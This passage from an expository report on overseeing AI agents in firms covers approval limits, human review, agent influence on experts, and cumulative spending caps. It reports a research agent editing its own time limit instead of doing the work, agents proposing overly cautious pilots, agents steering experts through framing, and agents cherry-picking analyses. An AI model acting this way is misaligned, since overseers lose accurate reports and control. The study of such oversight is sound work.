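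Knight also had no clear instructions for when to disconnect from the market. At 1,500 trades a second, a minute of discussion allows another 90,000 trades, so the limit has to stop the orders automatically.

### Undoing an action ten thousand times

Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares. Someone who buys 100 shares of a large company by mistake can usually sell them a moment later for almost the same price. Knight couldn't reverse its trades this way after trading 397 million shares, partly because those trades had moved the prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

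The wholesaler could have the same problem with surplus glasses. Suppose it paid $20 a case, and each 100 cases it sells off lowers the price by $1. Selling 100 cases would lose $100. But selling 1,000 cases would lower the price of every case by $10 and lose $10,000, which is a hundred times as much for ten times as many cases. In general, if selling *n* cases lowers the price by *kn*, the loss is

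$$kn \times n = kn^2.$$

Undoing a large number of actions also takes time and goodwill. If cancelling one order takes ten minutes, cancelling 10,400 would take more than 1,700 hours. A supplier might accept one return as a favour but refuse the fiftieth. Before letting an agent act alone, the firm should therefore work out how many of the agent's actions it could undo at once.

### Nike's surplus shoes

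Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong, but Nike's planning errors in 2000 took months to show their full effect. Nike used software from i2 to predict demand and plan how many shoes its factories should make. The software ignored some orders and duplicated others, according to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*. Its plans called for thousands too many Air Garnett basketball shoes and thousands too few Air Jordans. The Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste* reports that Nike made 5 million pairs of spring shoes it had no orders for.

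The software also deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners couldn't look up what they had asked each factory to make. Nike says it had fixed the problems by autumn 2000, but it still had the surplus shoes it had already ordered. When Nike warned investors about its profits in early 2001, it expected to need another six to nine months to sell the surplus, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*. Nike also had to make some of the shoes it was short of at the last minute and send them by air. i2 blamed the way Nike had customized the software.

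An emergency stop would have done little for Nike before anyone knew about the errors. Comparing factory orders with retailers' orders each week could have exposed them sooner. Nike also needed to keep its order records until the shoes had sold. The wholesaler could compare the volumes in its supplier contracts with sales each month, before the contracts end.

### Keeping strategic decisions open

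The effects of a strategic decision can take years to appear, so the firm needs a way out that lasts at least as long. It can start with a *pilot*, a small trial for a limited time. The wholesaler could move one warehouse's business to the marketplace for a year while keeping the lease and the core staff. The pilot should include the busiest season, since good results in a quiet month would prove little. The board should decide beforehand what result would end the pilot.

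A *break clause* lets one side end a contract early. Suppose the wholesaler needs storage near the marketplace's depot and can rent it for three years at $8,000 a month. For another $400 a month, the landlord will let the wholesaler leave after the first year. The clause costs $14,400 if the wholesaler stays all three years and saves a net $187,200 if it leaves after one, so it is worth buying if the chance of leaving is above about 7%. The wholesaler must give notice on time, and an agent could help by tracking the deadline.

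With *staged investment*, the board releases money in parts as the plan meets agreed targets. It might approve $50,000 to test packaging, then $200,000 for equipment if breakages stay below 1%. Each stage should produce information the board needs to decide on the next one, because otherwise the firm has only divided the same commitment into instalments.

The board can also give a decision an expiry date, as the manager does with the agent's permissions. If it approves marketplace sales for one year, the sales end then unless someone persuades the board to renew them. As with the smaller trials, no contract should run past that date.

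### The value of waiting for information

In a 1974 paper on developing natural land, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the advantage of keeping options open. If development is irreversible and later information could change the decision, leaving the land alone has extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits omits. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it invests. The investment therefore has to earn enough to cover both its own cost and the value of that option.

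Suppose the wholesaler's board thinks its plan to close the warehouses has an 80% chance of earning $2 million and a 20% chance of losing $5 million. A one-year pilot would reveal which outcome to expect. It would reduce the gain from a good plan by $400,000, mainly because of the delay, and the firm would lose $500,000 if it abandoned the plan afterwards.

| Choice | If the plan is good (80%) | If the plan is bad (20%) | Average |
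|---|---|---|---|
| Close all the warehouses now | +$2 million | −$5 million | +$600,000 |
| Run a pilot, then decide | +$1.6 million | −$500,000 | +$1.18 million |
| Keep the warehouses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pilot is worth $580,000 more on average than closing the warehouses now, even though closing them now looks profitable, because it lets the firm avoid the $5 million loss. With the same gains and losses, the pilot is better only when the chance of a bad plan is above about 8%, since below that the delay costs more than the information is worth.

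The pilot is less valuable if its result may be wrong. If the result were right only 80% of the time, and abandoning the plan cost $500,000 either way, the pilot's average value would fall to about $660,000, only slightly more than that of closing the warehouses now. If no result could change the board's mind, the pilot would only cause delay.

### The cost of keeping options open

While the wholesaler runs its pilot, a competitor could take the best position on the marketplace, or the fees could rise. The firm would also pay for warehouses that it might not need. Arrow and Fisher considered land that would still be there later, but a business opportunity may disappear.

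Partial commitment can also make a good plan fail. The marketplace might charge a small seller higher fees, and workers at the other two warehouses might leave because they expect to lose their jobs next. The pilot would then test a worse plan than the one the board was considering. Some investments, such as an automated packing line, produce nothing until they are complete.

An agent may propose a pilot for every decision because caution is easy to defend, much as some agents in the capital-allocation test moved too little money between divisions. The board should ask the agent what it expects to learn, what result would justify going ahead in full, and what the firm would lose by waiting. If the agent can't name a result that would change its recommendation, the board should make the decision without a pilot.

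## Getting real judgement from the people who approve

If the wholesaler's board asks its agent what a pilot would reveal, it depends on the agent for the answer. Most approvals have the same weakness. The directors can refuse a plan, but they may know little about it beyond what they were told by the agent, which has read the leases, counted the stock and compared the fees.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

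Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate can each investigate a set of projects, some of them disastrous. The boss picks the best project after investigating, but without investigating can't tell the projects apart and is safer accepting the subordinate's proposal than choosing blindly.

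Suppose the boss's investigation succeeds with probability $E$ and the subordinate's with probability $e$. The best project is worth $B$ to the boss, and it is also the subordinate's favourite with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise the subordinate's favourite is worth nothing to the boss. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the boss gets an average of

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

A boss who is certain to find the best project therefore gains $(1 - e\alpha)B$ compared with one who doesn't look. If the best plan for the warehouses is worth $1 million and the agent always finds its own favourite plan, the directors gain $500,000 by investigating when the agent's favourite matches theirs half the time. When it matches 95% of the time, they gain only $50,000. If the investigation costs $100,000, it makes sense to investigate in the first case and approve without looking in the second.

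But the directors have to guess $\alpha$, and thousands of good napkin orders could easily make them guess too high. If they believe it is 95% when it is 50%, they will skip an investigation worth five times its cost. The model also assumes that the subordinate never proposes anything worse than doing nothing, but an AI agent could propose a closure that loses $5 million.

In the model, a boss who often overrules an employee may discourage the employee from looking for good projects. This hardly applies to AI. An agent can still research its eleventh plan thoroughly after the board has rejected the first ten, so the directors can overrule it freely.

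*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, cites Aghion and Tirole to argue that people who formally authorize an AI agent's proposals may not really be deciding. The reasons differ between operational and strategic decisions. A manager who approves stock orders could check any one of them, but not all of them. A board has time to read its one closure plan, but it sees the question as the agent has framed it.

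### Operational approvals and the problem of volume

Some of the best data on routine approvals come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. The default settings require approval for each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

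Anthropic reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. The experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That could be better oversight, because a person who interrupts has at least noticed something. But the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and people who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session.

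Anthropic estimated that, across agents other companies built on its models, 73% of actions had a person involved in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. Being involved can mean much less than approving the action. If the wholesaler's agent takes 1,000 actions a week and the same proportion are irreversible, a manager could closely examine the eight irreversible ones, but not all 1,000.

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A careful reviewer would also accept nearly everything if nearly everything were fine, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show rubber-stamping, though it is often taken as evidence of it. The wholesaler's manager approves about 1,040 orders a year that exceed the agent's limit. If 1% are wrong, and the manager catches 80% of those and refuses no good orders, the approval rate is 99.2%. A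 manager who never read the orders would approve 100%, which is only about eight more a year. The firm therefore can't learn much about its manager from the approval rate. It needs to know what share of the bad orders the manager refused.

### Strategic approvals and the problem of framing

People still formally make most of the higher-level choices. Anthropic found that people make roughly seven in ten of the planning decisions in a typical coding session, but leave about four in five of the decisions about execution to Claude. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), people working with AI reported who had proposed each option and who had chosen it. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and 85.5% of those about methods. But in 55.4% of the decisions about methods, a person chose an option that AI had proposed. In Fama and Jensen's terms, AI initiated these decisions and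 people ratified them.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much influence an agent has in this position. They asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to work with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized an advisory service for farms, and the specialists had to recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%.

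Each analysis involved five decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the decisions. The last column of the table gives similar choices in the wholesaler's closure plan.

| Decision | The two options | A similar choice at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating cost | Total sales, or profit per order |
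| Method of comparison | Adjust for existing differences between farms, or compare how they changed over time | Compare with firms that have no warehouses, or with the firm's own past |
| Who counts | All member farms, or only enrolled ones | All customers, or only those who order online |
| Weighting | Count each farm equally, or by production | Count each restaurant equally, or by what it spends |
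| Recommendation | Extend the service, or end it | Keep the warehouses, or close them |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. The specialists didn't know about the coin flips. On the first four decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence.

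Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% in a passage about people who authorize major decisions, but the figure covers choices of method. On the final recommendation, the agent's preference shifted people's choices by only 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly. Its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a board could reject an agent's opinion about the warehouses and still reach the conclusion that the agent's choice of measures had made likely.

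The specialists later recalled most of their decisions correctly, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. So the wholesaler couldn't find out how much its agent had influenced the directors just by asking them.

The study has some weaknesses. It covered one invented case, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Both options were also reasonable, so someone short of time had little reason to argue with a competent assistant. The agent did make the work better and faster. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious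 flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Banning agents from preparing board papers would therefore probably make the papers worse.

People don't always defer to AI. In a negotiation game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants bypassed the AI in 45–57% of turns. They gave up some material gains to keep their offers socially acceptable, while an AI that negotiated on its own made larger gains. Bargainers know what they want and how an offer will look to the other side, whereas few people have strong opinions about how to weight farms in a dataset. Similarly, the directors are more likely to challenge a plan to dismiss the drivers than the comparison year used in the plan.

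### An AI chief executive for a vending business

If people are too busy or too easily led, a firm might ask another AI agent to supervise. Anthropic and Andon Labs tried this in the second phase of their office shop experiment (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). In the first phase, an agent called Claudius had lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free items. For the second, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, a database of customers and suppliers, a web browser, and access to what each item had cost. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets and had to approve all financial decisions.

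The new supervisor, Seymour Cash, approved nearly 90% of requests to treat customers leniently. It refused more than a hundred but granted about eight times as many. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. An owner who tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved, but Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it.

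The two agents ran on the same model and made some of the same mistakes. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. On some nights the agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Claudius accepted, without evidence, that a large group of staff had voted on a name for the chief executive, and then announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job itself. Anthropic's staff had to restore Seymour Cash to the post.

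The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic writes that this may have been in spite of the chief executive. It credits set procedures with much more of the improvement. Before quoting for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, also helped, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

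Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions along the way, and employees gradually got tired of tricking the shop, so nobody can tell exactly how much each change contributed. Still, the result fits Li and Hai's finding that copies of one model make the same errors. Extra layers of approval add little when their errors overlap. The wholesaler would probably gain more by making its agent check the contract price and last year's order before buying anything than by giving it an AI boss.

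A supervisor built on a different model might avoid some of these mistakes, but what it reads first could still mislead it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even though the judge could inspect the evidence. So if the purchasing agent attaches a note saying it has already confirmed the price, an AI supervisor may accept a wrong price. Telling the supervisor to ignore every note isn't a complete solution, because making judges resist such claims also removed some useful corrections. AI supervisors are still useful where there is far more activity than people could read, as AI companies have found with their own agents.

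### Options that don't all come from the agent

A board can regain some real authority by getting alternatives from someone other than the agent. The wholesaler could ask its warehouse supervisor to draft a plan for keeping the warehouses before anyone circulates the agent's plan for closing them. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest an option that takes less work, in which the agent presents the strongest case for each side. They didn't test this in their trial, and the agent would still choose which two sides to present.

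Giving two agents opposite briefs could expose more. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned agents opposing beliefs on questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents analysed the same data but often reached opposite conclusions, because they tried different analyses and selected those that fitted their beliefs. The wholesaler's directors couldn't trust either of their two agents alone. But if one found that closing the warehouses saves $600,000 a year and the other that it costs $200,000, the directors could look for the assumptions behind the $800,000 difference and investigate those themselves.

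The person who commissions the analysis can also bias it. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three commercial agents searched identical sets of simulated data for a signal that could predict investment returns. The researchers sometimes added a sentence about what earlier work had supposedly found.

| Agent | Found a signal after a sceptical sentence | With no added sentence | After an optimistic sentence |
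|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The optimistic sentence produced more positive conclusions even when the data contained no signal. An owner who asks the agent to "show how much we'd save by closing the warehouses" may therefore get a larger figure than one who asks it to compare the costs of closing and keeping them. The wholesaler should include the exact request in the board's papers so the directors can see whether its wording favoured a particular answer.

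Agents also start with their own beliefs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) notes that the record of a decision rarely includes these beliefs, and that users may be wrong about what an agent believes. The researchers measured their agents' beliefs before the analysis began. The wholesaler could do the same by asking its agent what it expects to find before giving it the accounts. If the agent expects the marketplace to be cheaper and then reports that it is, the directors should look more closely at the analyses it tried and dropped.

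### Writing down a view first

Before reading the agent's plan, each director could also write a short note on what the firm should do with the warehouses and what evidence would change their mind. This would help partly because experts are poor at reporting what influences their judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience relied on those prices as much as students did, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

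A note won't necessarily stop a director from following the agent. When the specialists in the farming study had already taken a side, they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to the agent's influence. But a written note can make the change visible. If four of five directors wanted to keep the warehouses on Monday and all five vote to close them on Thursday, the chair can ask the four who switched what new fact persuaded them. They may have a good answer, since the agent may have found something they didn't know.

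Turner suggests that whoever signs an analysis should be able to explain why the choices made in it suit the question and how the alternatives would change the conclusion. For example, a director isn't ready to vote on closing the warehouses if they can't say whether closing them would still look profitable with each restaurant counted equally. This takes hours, so it makes sense for a handful of strategic decisions a year, but not for operational ones like ordering napkins.

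### Planting flawed proposals

When decisions are frequent, a firm can measure reviewers' attention by slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results their assessors already know. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the people who approve AI agents' decisions in the same way, by measuring the share of flawed proposals they override. They found no published test of this kind on the people who review AI agents' work at the leading AI companies, although red teams have tested the AI monitors there.

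The wholesaler could plant one bad order a week among the twenty or so its manager approves. The order might ask for ten times the usual number of glasses, or use last year's price. The program that issues purchase orders would keep a list of the planted ones and cancel any the manager approved, so that none reached a supplier. The planted orders might also help the manager stay alert, because with a real error rate of 1%, the manager would otherwise see a bad order only about once every five weeks.

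A manager who caught 14 of 20 bad orders over twenty weeks would have a measured rate of 70%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The firm can use the measured rate in the earlier calculation of what review is worth. If the manager catches only half of the bad orders instead of the assumed 80%, approval is worthwhile only when a mistake would lose more than $1,000, up from $625. The firm then has to improve the review, perhaps by giving the manager more time, or accept that many of these approvals aren't worthwhile.

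Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how well people do in their normal work. A manager who gets into trouble for every missed order may also start refusing anything unusual, so the firm should count wrong refusals as well.

Planted flaws work less well for strategic decisions because boards make so few of them. Even if the directors caught both of two planted flaws in a year, their overall catch rate could be as low as 22%. Planting a false figure in a real closure plan could also damage the directors' trust in every other figure. A practice session with a fictional plan would be safer, and might still reveal weaknesses, such as no director asking where the customer forecast came from.

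### Fewer and larger approvals

The $2,000 limit cuts the manager's approvals from two hundred a week to about twenty. The manager could also review them in one sitting each day, grouped by supplier, instead of answering a prompt whenever the agent sends one. Three large orders for glasses from one supplier might look normal separately but excessive together. The manager still needs to be able to reject individual orders, because a single approve button for the whole group would let a bad order through with the good ones.

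The evidence for this is indirect. Experienced Claude Code users approved less and interrupted more, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether this helped them catch more mistakes. DORA's surveys of software teams give some reason for caution, since bundling changes into larger releases may make faults harder to find. Grouping probably helps most when the items share a supplier, a budget or a deadline, because the manager can then check for things that no single order would show.

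### Is the approver the right safeguard?

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh doubt that better approvals can solve the problem. They studied coding agents in a computational biology laboratory and argue that companies often rely on users to keep agents safe without giving users the means to do so. They cite OpenAI's promise to users of its agent mode that "you're always in control".

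In their account, people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, and have real control over it. They say a pause button is no help to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They describe how the start-up Sakana AI set a time limit on its research agent's experiments, and the agent tried to edit the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. Someone who saw only the finished result might never have known. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests something similar, since the boss gains less from investigating as $\alpha$ rises.

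They also object that a user who is formally accountable but can't see how the agent reached its decisions becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame for failures that other people shaped. They want companies that build agents to provide better controls and clearer records of the work behind each result. They want organizations that use agents to ensure that overseers have time, training, authority and relevant expertise, and to arrange independent review of incidents.

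The best reply accepts much of this, but places more of the oversight before the agent starts work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people can exercise much of their control at that stage. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the agent's purpose, and looking at overall patterns would be too crude to protect a colleague's unpublished results. So the head writes down rules, values and conditions for escalation, lets the agent work within them, and revises them after inspecting what it did. The agent still has to stop and ask for approval when one of those conditions arises.

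A human assistant would pick up many of these expectations from colleagues, but the head has to spell them out for an agent. This is the proposal's weak point, because nobody can write a rule for a situation they haven't imagined. The head might forbid the agent to share unpublished data but not think to forbid it to mention that a paper is nearly finished. The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues don't test whether writing such rules prevents more harm than approving actions. If the agent also drafts the rules, its framing could influence them as easily as it influenced the specialists' choice of method.

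The two positions overlap, because Passi and Singh treat setting an agent's tasks and permissions beforehand, which they call steering, as one of three necessary practices, alongside monitoring the agent and auditing its work. The sharper disagreement is over blame. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets the rules must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. This seems fair to the wholesaler's owner, who sets the agent's limits and can change them. Holding a clerk responsible would be unfair if the clerk has ten seconds for each order, can't see the supplier's emails and can't change the limits. If such an order goes wrong, the owner should explain it, even though the clerk approved it.

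## Catching small decisions that add up to a strategic one

A manager who reads every order carefully can still miss their combined effect. Suppose the agent always buys glasses from whichever supplier is cheapest that day. Each order is sensible and easy to approve. But after a year, one supplier may have all the wholesaler's business, and its nearest rival may have closed its local depot. The wholesaler would then depend on a single supplier, although nobody proposed or approved that.

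This is a serious objection to sorting decisions by level, because the firm sorts each decision when it comes up, and none of these orders looked strategic at the time.

### Strategies that nobody planned

Henry Mintzberg, a management researcher, defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions" in *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978). By this definition, a firm can have a strategy that nobody planned. A strategy is *deliberate* if people intended the pattern beforehand, and *emergent* if the pattern formed without anyone intending it or despite a different intention. After about eight years of research, Mintzberg (1979) concluded that almost all strategies seem to be at least partly emergent.

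*Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) describes eight types of strategy on a range from fully deliberate to fully emergent. In a planned strategy, leaders state precise intentions and control how people carry them out. In an umbrella strategy, leaders set boundaries and let others decide what to do within them. An agent with authority limits works under an umbrella strategy. The firm chose the limits deliberately, but the pattern of the agent's choices within them is emergent.

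Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School studied how such patterns form when companies allocate money. In *From Resource Allocation to Strategy* (2005), Bower and Gilbert argue that a company's actual strategy often comes less from its formal statements than from commitments people make at every level. Junior managers choose which ideas to propose, and their superiors choose which to fund. In Harvard Business Review, Bower and Gilbert later suggested that top managers might focus less on the formal strategy and more on how the company allocates resources.

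Small decisions can add up to a good strategic change. Intel had a rule that gave factory capacity to the chips that earned the most per silicon wafer. By following it, planners gradually moved capacity from memory chips to microprocessors, so much of the shift had already happened when top managers decided to leave the memory business in 1985. A firm that blocked every unplanned shift would lose changes like this one.

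*The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) describes how a series of reasonable choices can lead to a bad result. Passenger trains to Ithaca, New York, kept running in weather that stopped cars and planes. But on ordinary days most travellers preferred to drive, fly or take a bus, so the railway lost money and ended the service. Each traveller decided only how to make one trip. Nobody asked them whether they would pay a little to keep the trains as a backup, and they might have said yes. The wholesaler's orders have the same problem, because each is based on today's prices and not on the value of having a second supplier.

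An agent could make this problem worse because even a slight preference would push all its orders in the same direction, while the different habits of ten buyers may partly cancel out. But the agent's orders are all in one database, so the pattern is also easier to find if someone looks.

### How Zillow came to own $3.8 billion of houses

Zillow, an American property-listings company, is a well-documented example, although it used pricing software and employees rather than AI agents. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, made small repairs and resold them. An algorithm forecast what each house would sell for a few months later, and Zillow's offer allowed for repairs and a small profit. More than a hundred analysts checked the algorithm's figures against sales of similar houses, according to the Wall Street Journal reporters Parker and Putzier (2021), in *What Went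 Wrong With Zillow?*

On Zillow's November 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had wanted to be a "market maker", not a "market risk taker". It planned to earn money by making sales quick and easy, without betting on house prices. It aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even.

In early 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's algorithm forecast. The company made more than twice the profit it expected on its sales, but it was behind on purchases and losing ground to its rival Opendoor. Executives started Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up. As Parker and Putzier report, Zillow added automatic increases to its offers, one of which could raise a price by as much as 7%. Analysts could still suggest a price, but the system then raised it. Some employees warned that Zillow was paying too much, and managers mostly left their concerns unaddressed or told them the model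 was working as intended.

On a $350,000 house, a 7% increase is $24,500, while a 2% profit is $7,000. Choosing the increase was a tactical decision because it set a rule for thousands of offers, much as Robodebt's averaging rule did for debts.

Zillow bought more than 3,800 houses in the second quarter of 2021, over twice as many as in the first. In the third quarter, it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032. Its accounts show that its inventory grew from $491 million in December 2020 to $3.76 billion in September 2021, while its borrowing under credit facilities rose from $670 million to $2.67 billion.

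Repairs fell behind too. Contractors said Zillow paid less than its competitors for the same work, and some stopped working for it, according to Business Insider reporting summarized by Inman (2021). One employee said it cost $225 a day to hold a house. At that rate, a 90-day delay would cost about $20,000, nearly three times the $7,000 that Zillow would earn from a 2% profit on a $350,000 house.

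Then price growth slowed. Zillow paused new purchases in October and announced on 2 November that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses, and planned to cut a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021). Fortune (2022) describes one house that Zillow bought for $350,000, listed for $366,000 and sold three months later for $329,000. The Real Deal (2022) reported that the business lost about $880 million in 2021, although the remaining houses sold faster and at smaller losses than Zillow had expected.

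### Bad forecasts or too many houses?

Barton mainly blamed the forecasts. Zillow went from an average profit of 5.76% per house in the second quarter to an expected average loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Forecasting errors explain why Zillow lost money on a typical house, but not why it owned so many houses.

The $304 million write-down came to about $31,000 for each house Zillow bought in the third quarter. If it had bought 3,800 houses again and been equally wrong about each, the write-down would have been about $119 million. This estimate is rough, because if Zillow had bought fewer houses, it might also have paid less for them and repaired them sooner. But it suggests that the growth in purchases more than doubled the loss.

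Buying more houses protects a company against some errors. An algorithm that overlooks a leaking roof in one house may overlook a new kitchen in another, and such errors partly cancel out over thousands of purchases. A wrong forecast for the whole market or an automatic increase doesn't cancel out, because it affects many houses in the same direction.

On the same call, chief financial officer Allen Parker said Zillow decided to buy faster after its first-quarter results, when its models weren't keeping up with rising prices. By this account, Zillow corrected for forecasts that were too low just before they became too high. Barton said Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but could not avoid risking far more capital as the business grew.

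Employees put more blame on deliberately bidding above the forecast, which isn't a forecasting error. Investors suing Zillow similarly allege that it credited its growth to better pricing models and strong demand when the automatic increases were driving it, according to a court summary that Zillow (2026) reprinted in a petition to the US Supreme Court. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, so these remain allegations.

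In *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), Stanford finance professor Amit Seru offers another explanation. Sellers know about noise and bad repairs that an algorithm can't detect. If Zillow offers an average price, owners of bad houses accept and owners of good ones refuse. But sellers had this advantage all along, so it doesn't easily explain a swing from profit to loss within two quarters. It would explain more if Zillow had started buying unusual houses, which are harder to value, as Seru thinks it did.

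The market also explains only part of what happened. Opendoor and Offerpad faced the same slowdown and stayed in business, though both reported losses that quarter. Parker and Putzier cite an analysis of Phoenix in which Zillow's median purchase price rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September, and by then competitors had started to pull back.

Zillow's growth was partly deliberate, because executives chose to speed up its purchases. But they had not set out to make the company what Barton called "a leveraged housing trader", meaning one that borrows to bet on house prices. It became one through thousands of purchases, each routine for a business that buys houses.

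### Two ways for small amounts to grow

The wholesaler's orders could add up to a similar mistake. Suppose it raises its agent's limit to $5,000 an order and sets no limit on the total. If the agent places 40 $5,000 orders a day with one supplier, it commits the firm to $200,000 a day, or $50 million over 250 working days. The manager would have to approve a single $6,000 order but none of these. Someone who checked one in twenty would look at 500 orders and might find nothing wrong with any of them.

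Small changes can also compound. Suppose the agent is allowed to change the firm's selling prices by up to 1% a week, and it raises them by 1% every week. The table shows the price of a case of napkins that starts at $20.

| Week | Price | Rise since last week | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.20 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | $21.02 | 1% | 5% |
| 13 | $22.76 | 1% | 14% |
| 26 | $25.91 | 1% | 30% |
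| 52 | $33.55 | 1% | 68% |

The price rises 68% over the year rather than 52% because each increase applies to an already raised price. By then many small cafés may have left, and the firm may mostly serve hotels that care less about price. Choosing which customers to serve is a strategic decision, but here it would result from 52 adjustments that were each within the limit.

### Limits on totals

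To stop orders from adding up like this, the firm needs *cumulative limits*, which cap the total over a period. The wholesaler's matrix already caps outstanding orders with one supplier at $25,000, which would stop the agent after five orders of $5,000. But if the supplier delivers every evening and gets paid at once, the outstanding balance returns to zero overnight. The agent could then spend $25,000 every day, or $6.25 million over 250 working days.

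The firm can set the cumulative limit by asking who would have to approve the same total as a single contract. Since the purchasing manager can't sign a contract for more than $100,000, orders outside any contract should go to the finance director once their total with one supplier exceeds $100,000 within twelve months. At $25,000 a day, that would happen on the fifth day. For a supplier with a contract, the limit can be 20% above the contract volume.

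The period should roll forward each day. If the limit reset every January, the agent could spend the full amount on 31 December and again on 1 January.

Supplier limits won't stop an agent from buying $100,000 of glasses from each of ten suppliers. The wholesaler would then have $1 million of stock that would all lose value if demand for glasses fell, so it also needs a limit for each market, such as glassware. Zillow could have capped the value of its unsold houses in each city, as well as across the country.

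The main drawback of these limits is delay. If a busy Christmas uses up the glassware limit, the agent may have to stop ordering just when restaurants need glasses most. A warning at 80% gives the finance director time to raise the limit. If each of the 30 contracts has a one-in-ten chance each year of passing its limit for an innocent reason, the firm would get about three false alarms a year, which is a small inconvenience for preventing a runaway total.

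It also matters who can raise the limit. Zillow's executives could see inventory growing in the company's accounts, and they wanted to buy faster, so they would probably have raised any limit they controlled. A limit that only the board could raise might at least have forced a discussion. For the same reason, if the wholesaler's purchasing manager gets a bonus for growth, the owner should control the limit on the total.

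### One limit for every copy of an agent

Firms can run many copies of an agent at once. If the wholesaler runs ten copies and gives each a $25,000 limit with a supplier, together they can commit $250,000 while each copy's records look normal. The copies should therefore share one limit, tracked by a program outside all of them.

That program has to set the money aside before it releases an order. Otherwise, two copies could check the balance at the same moment, when $5,000 is left, and both spend it. The program should also count suppliers with the same owner as one supplier and include orders that employees place themselves.

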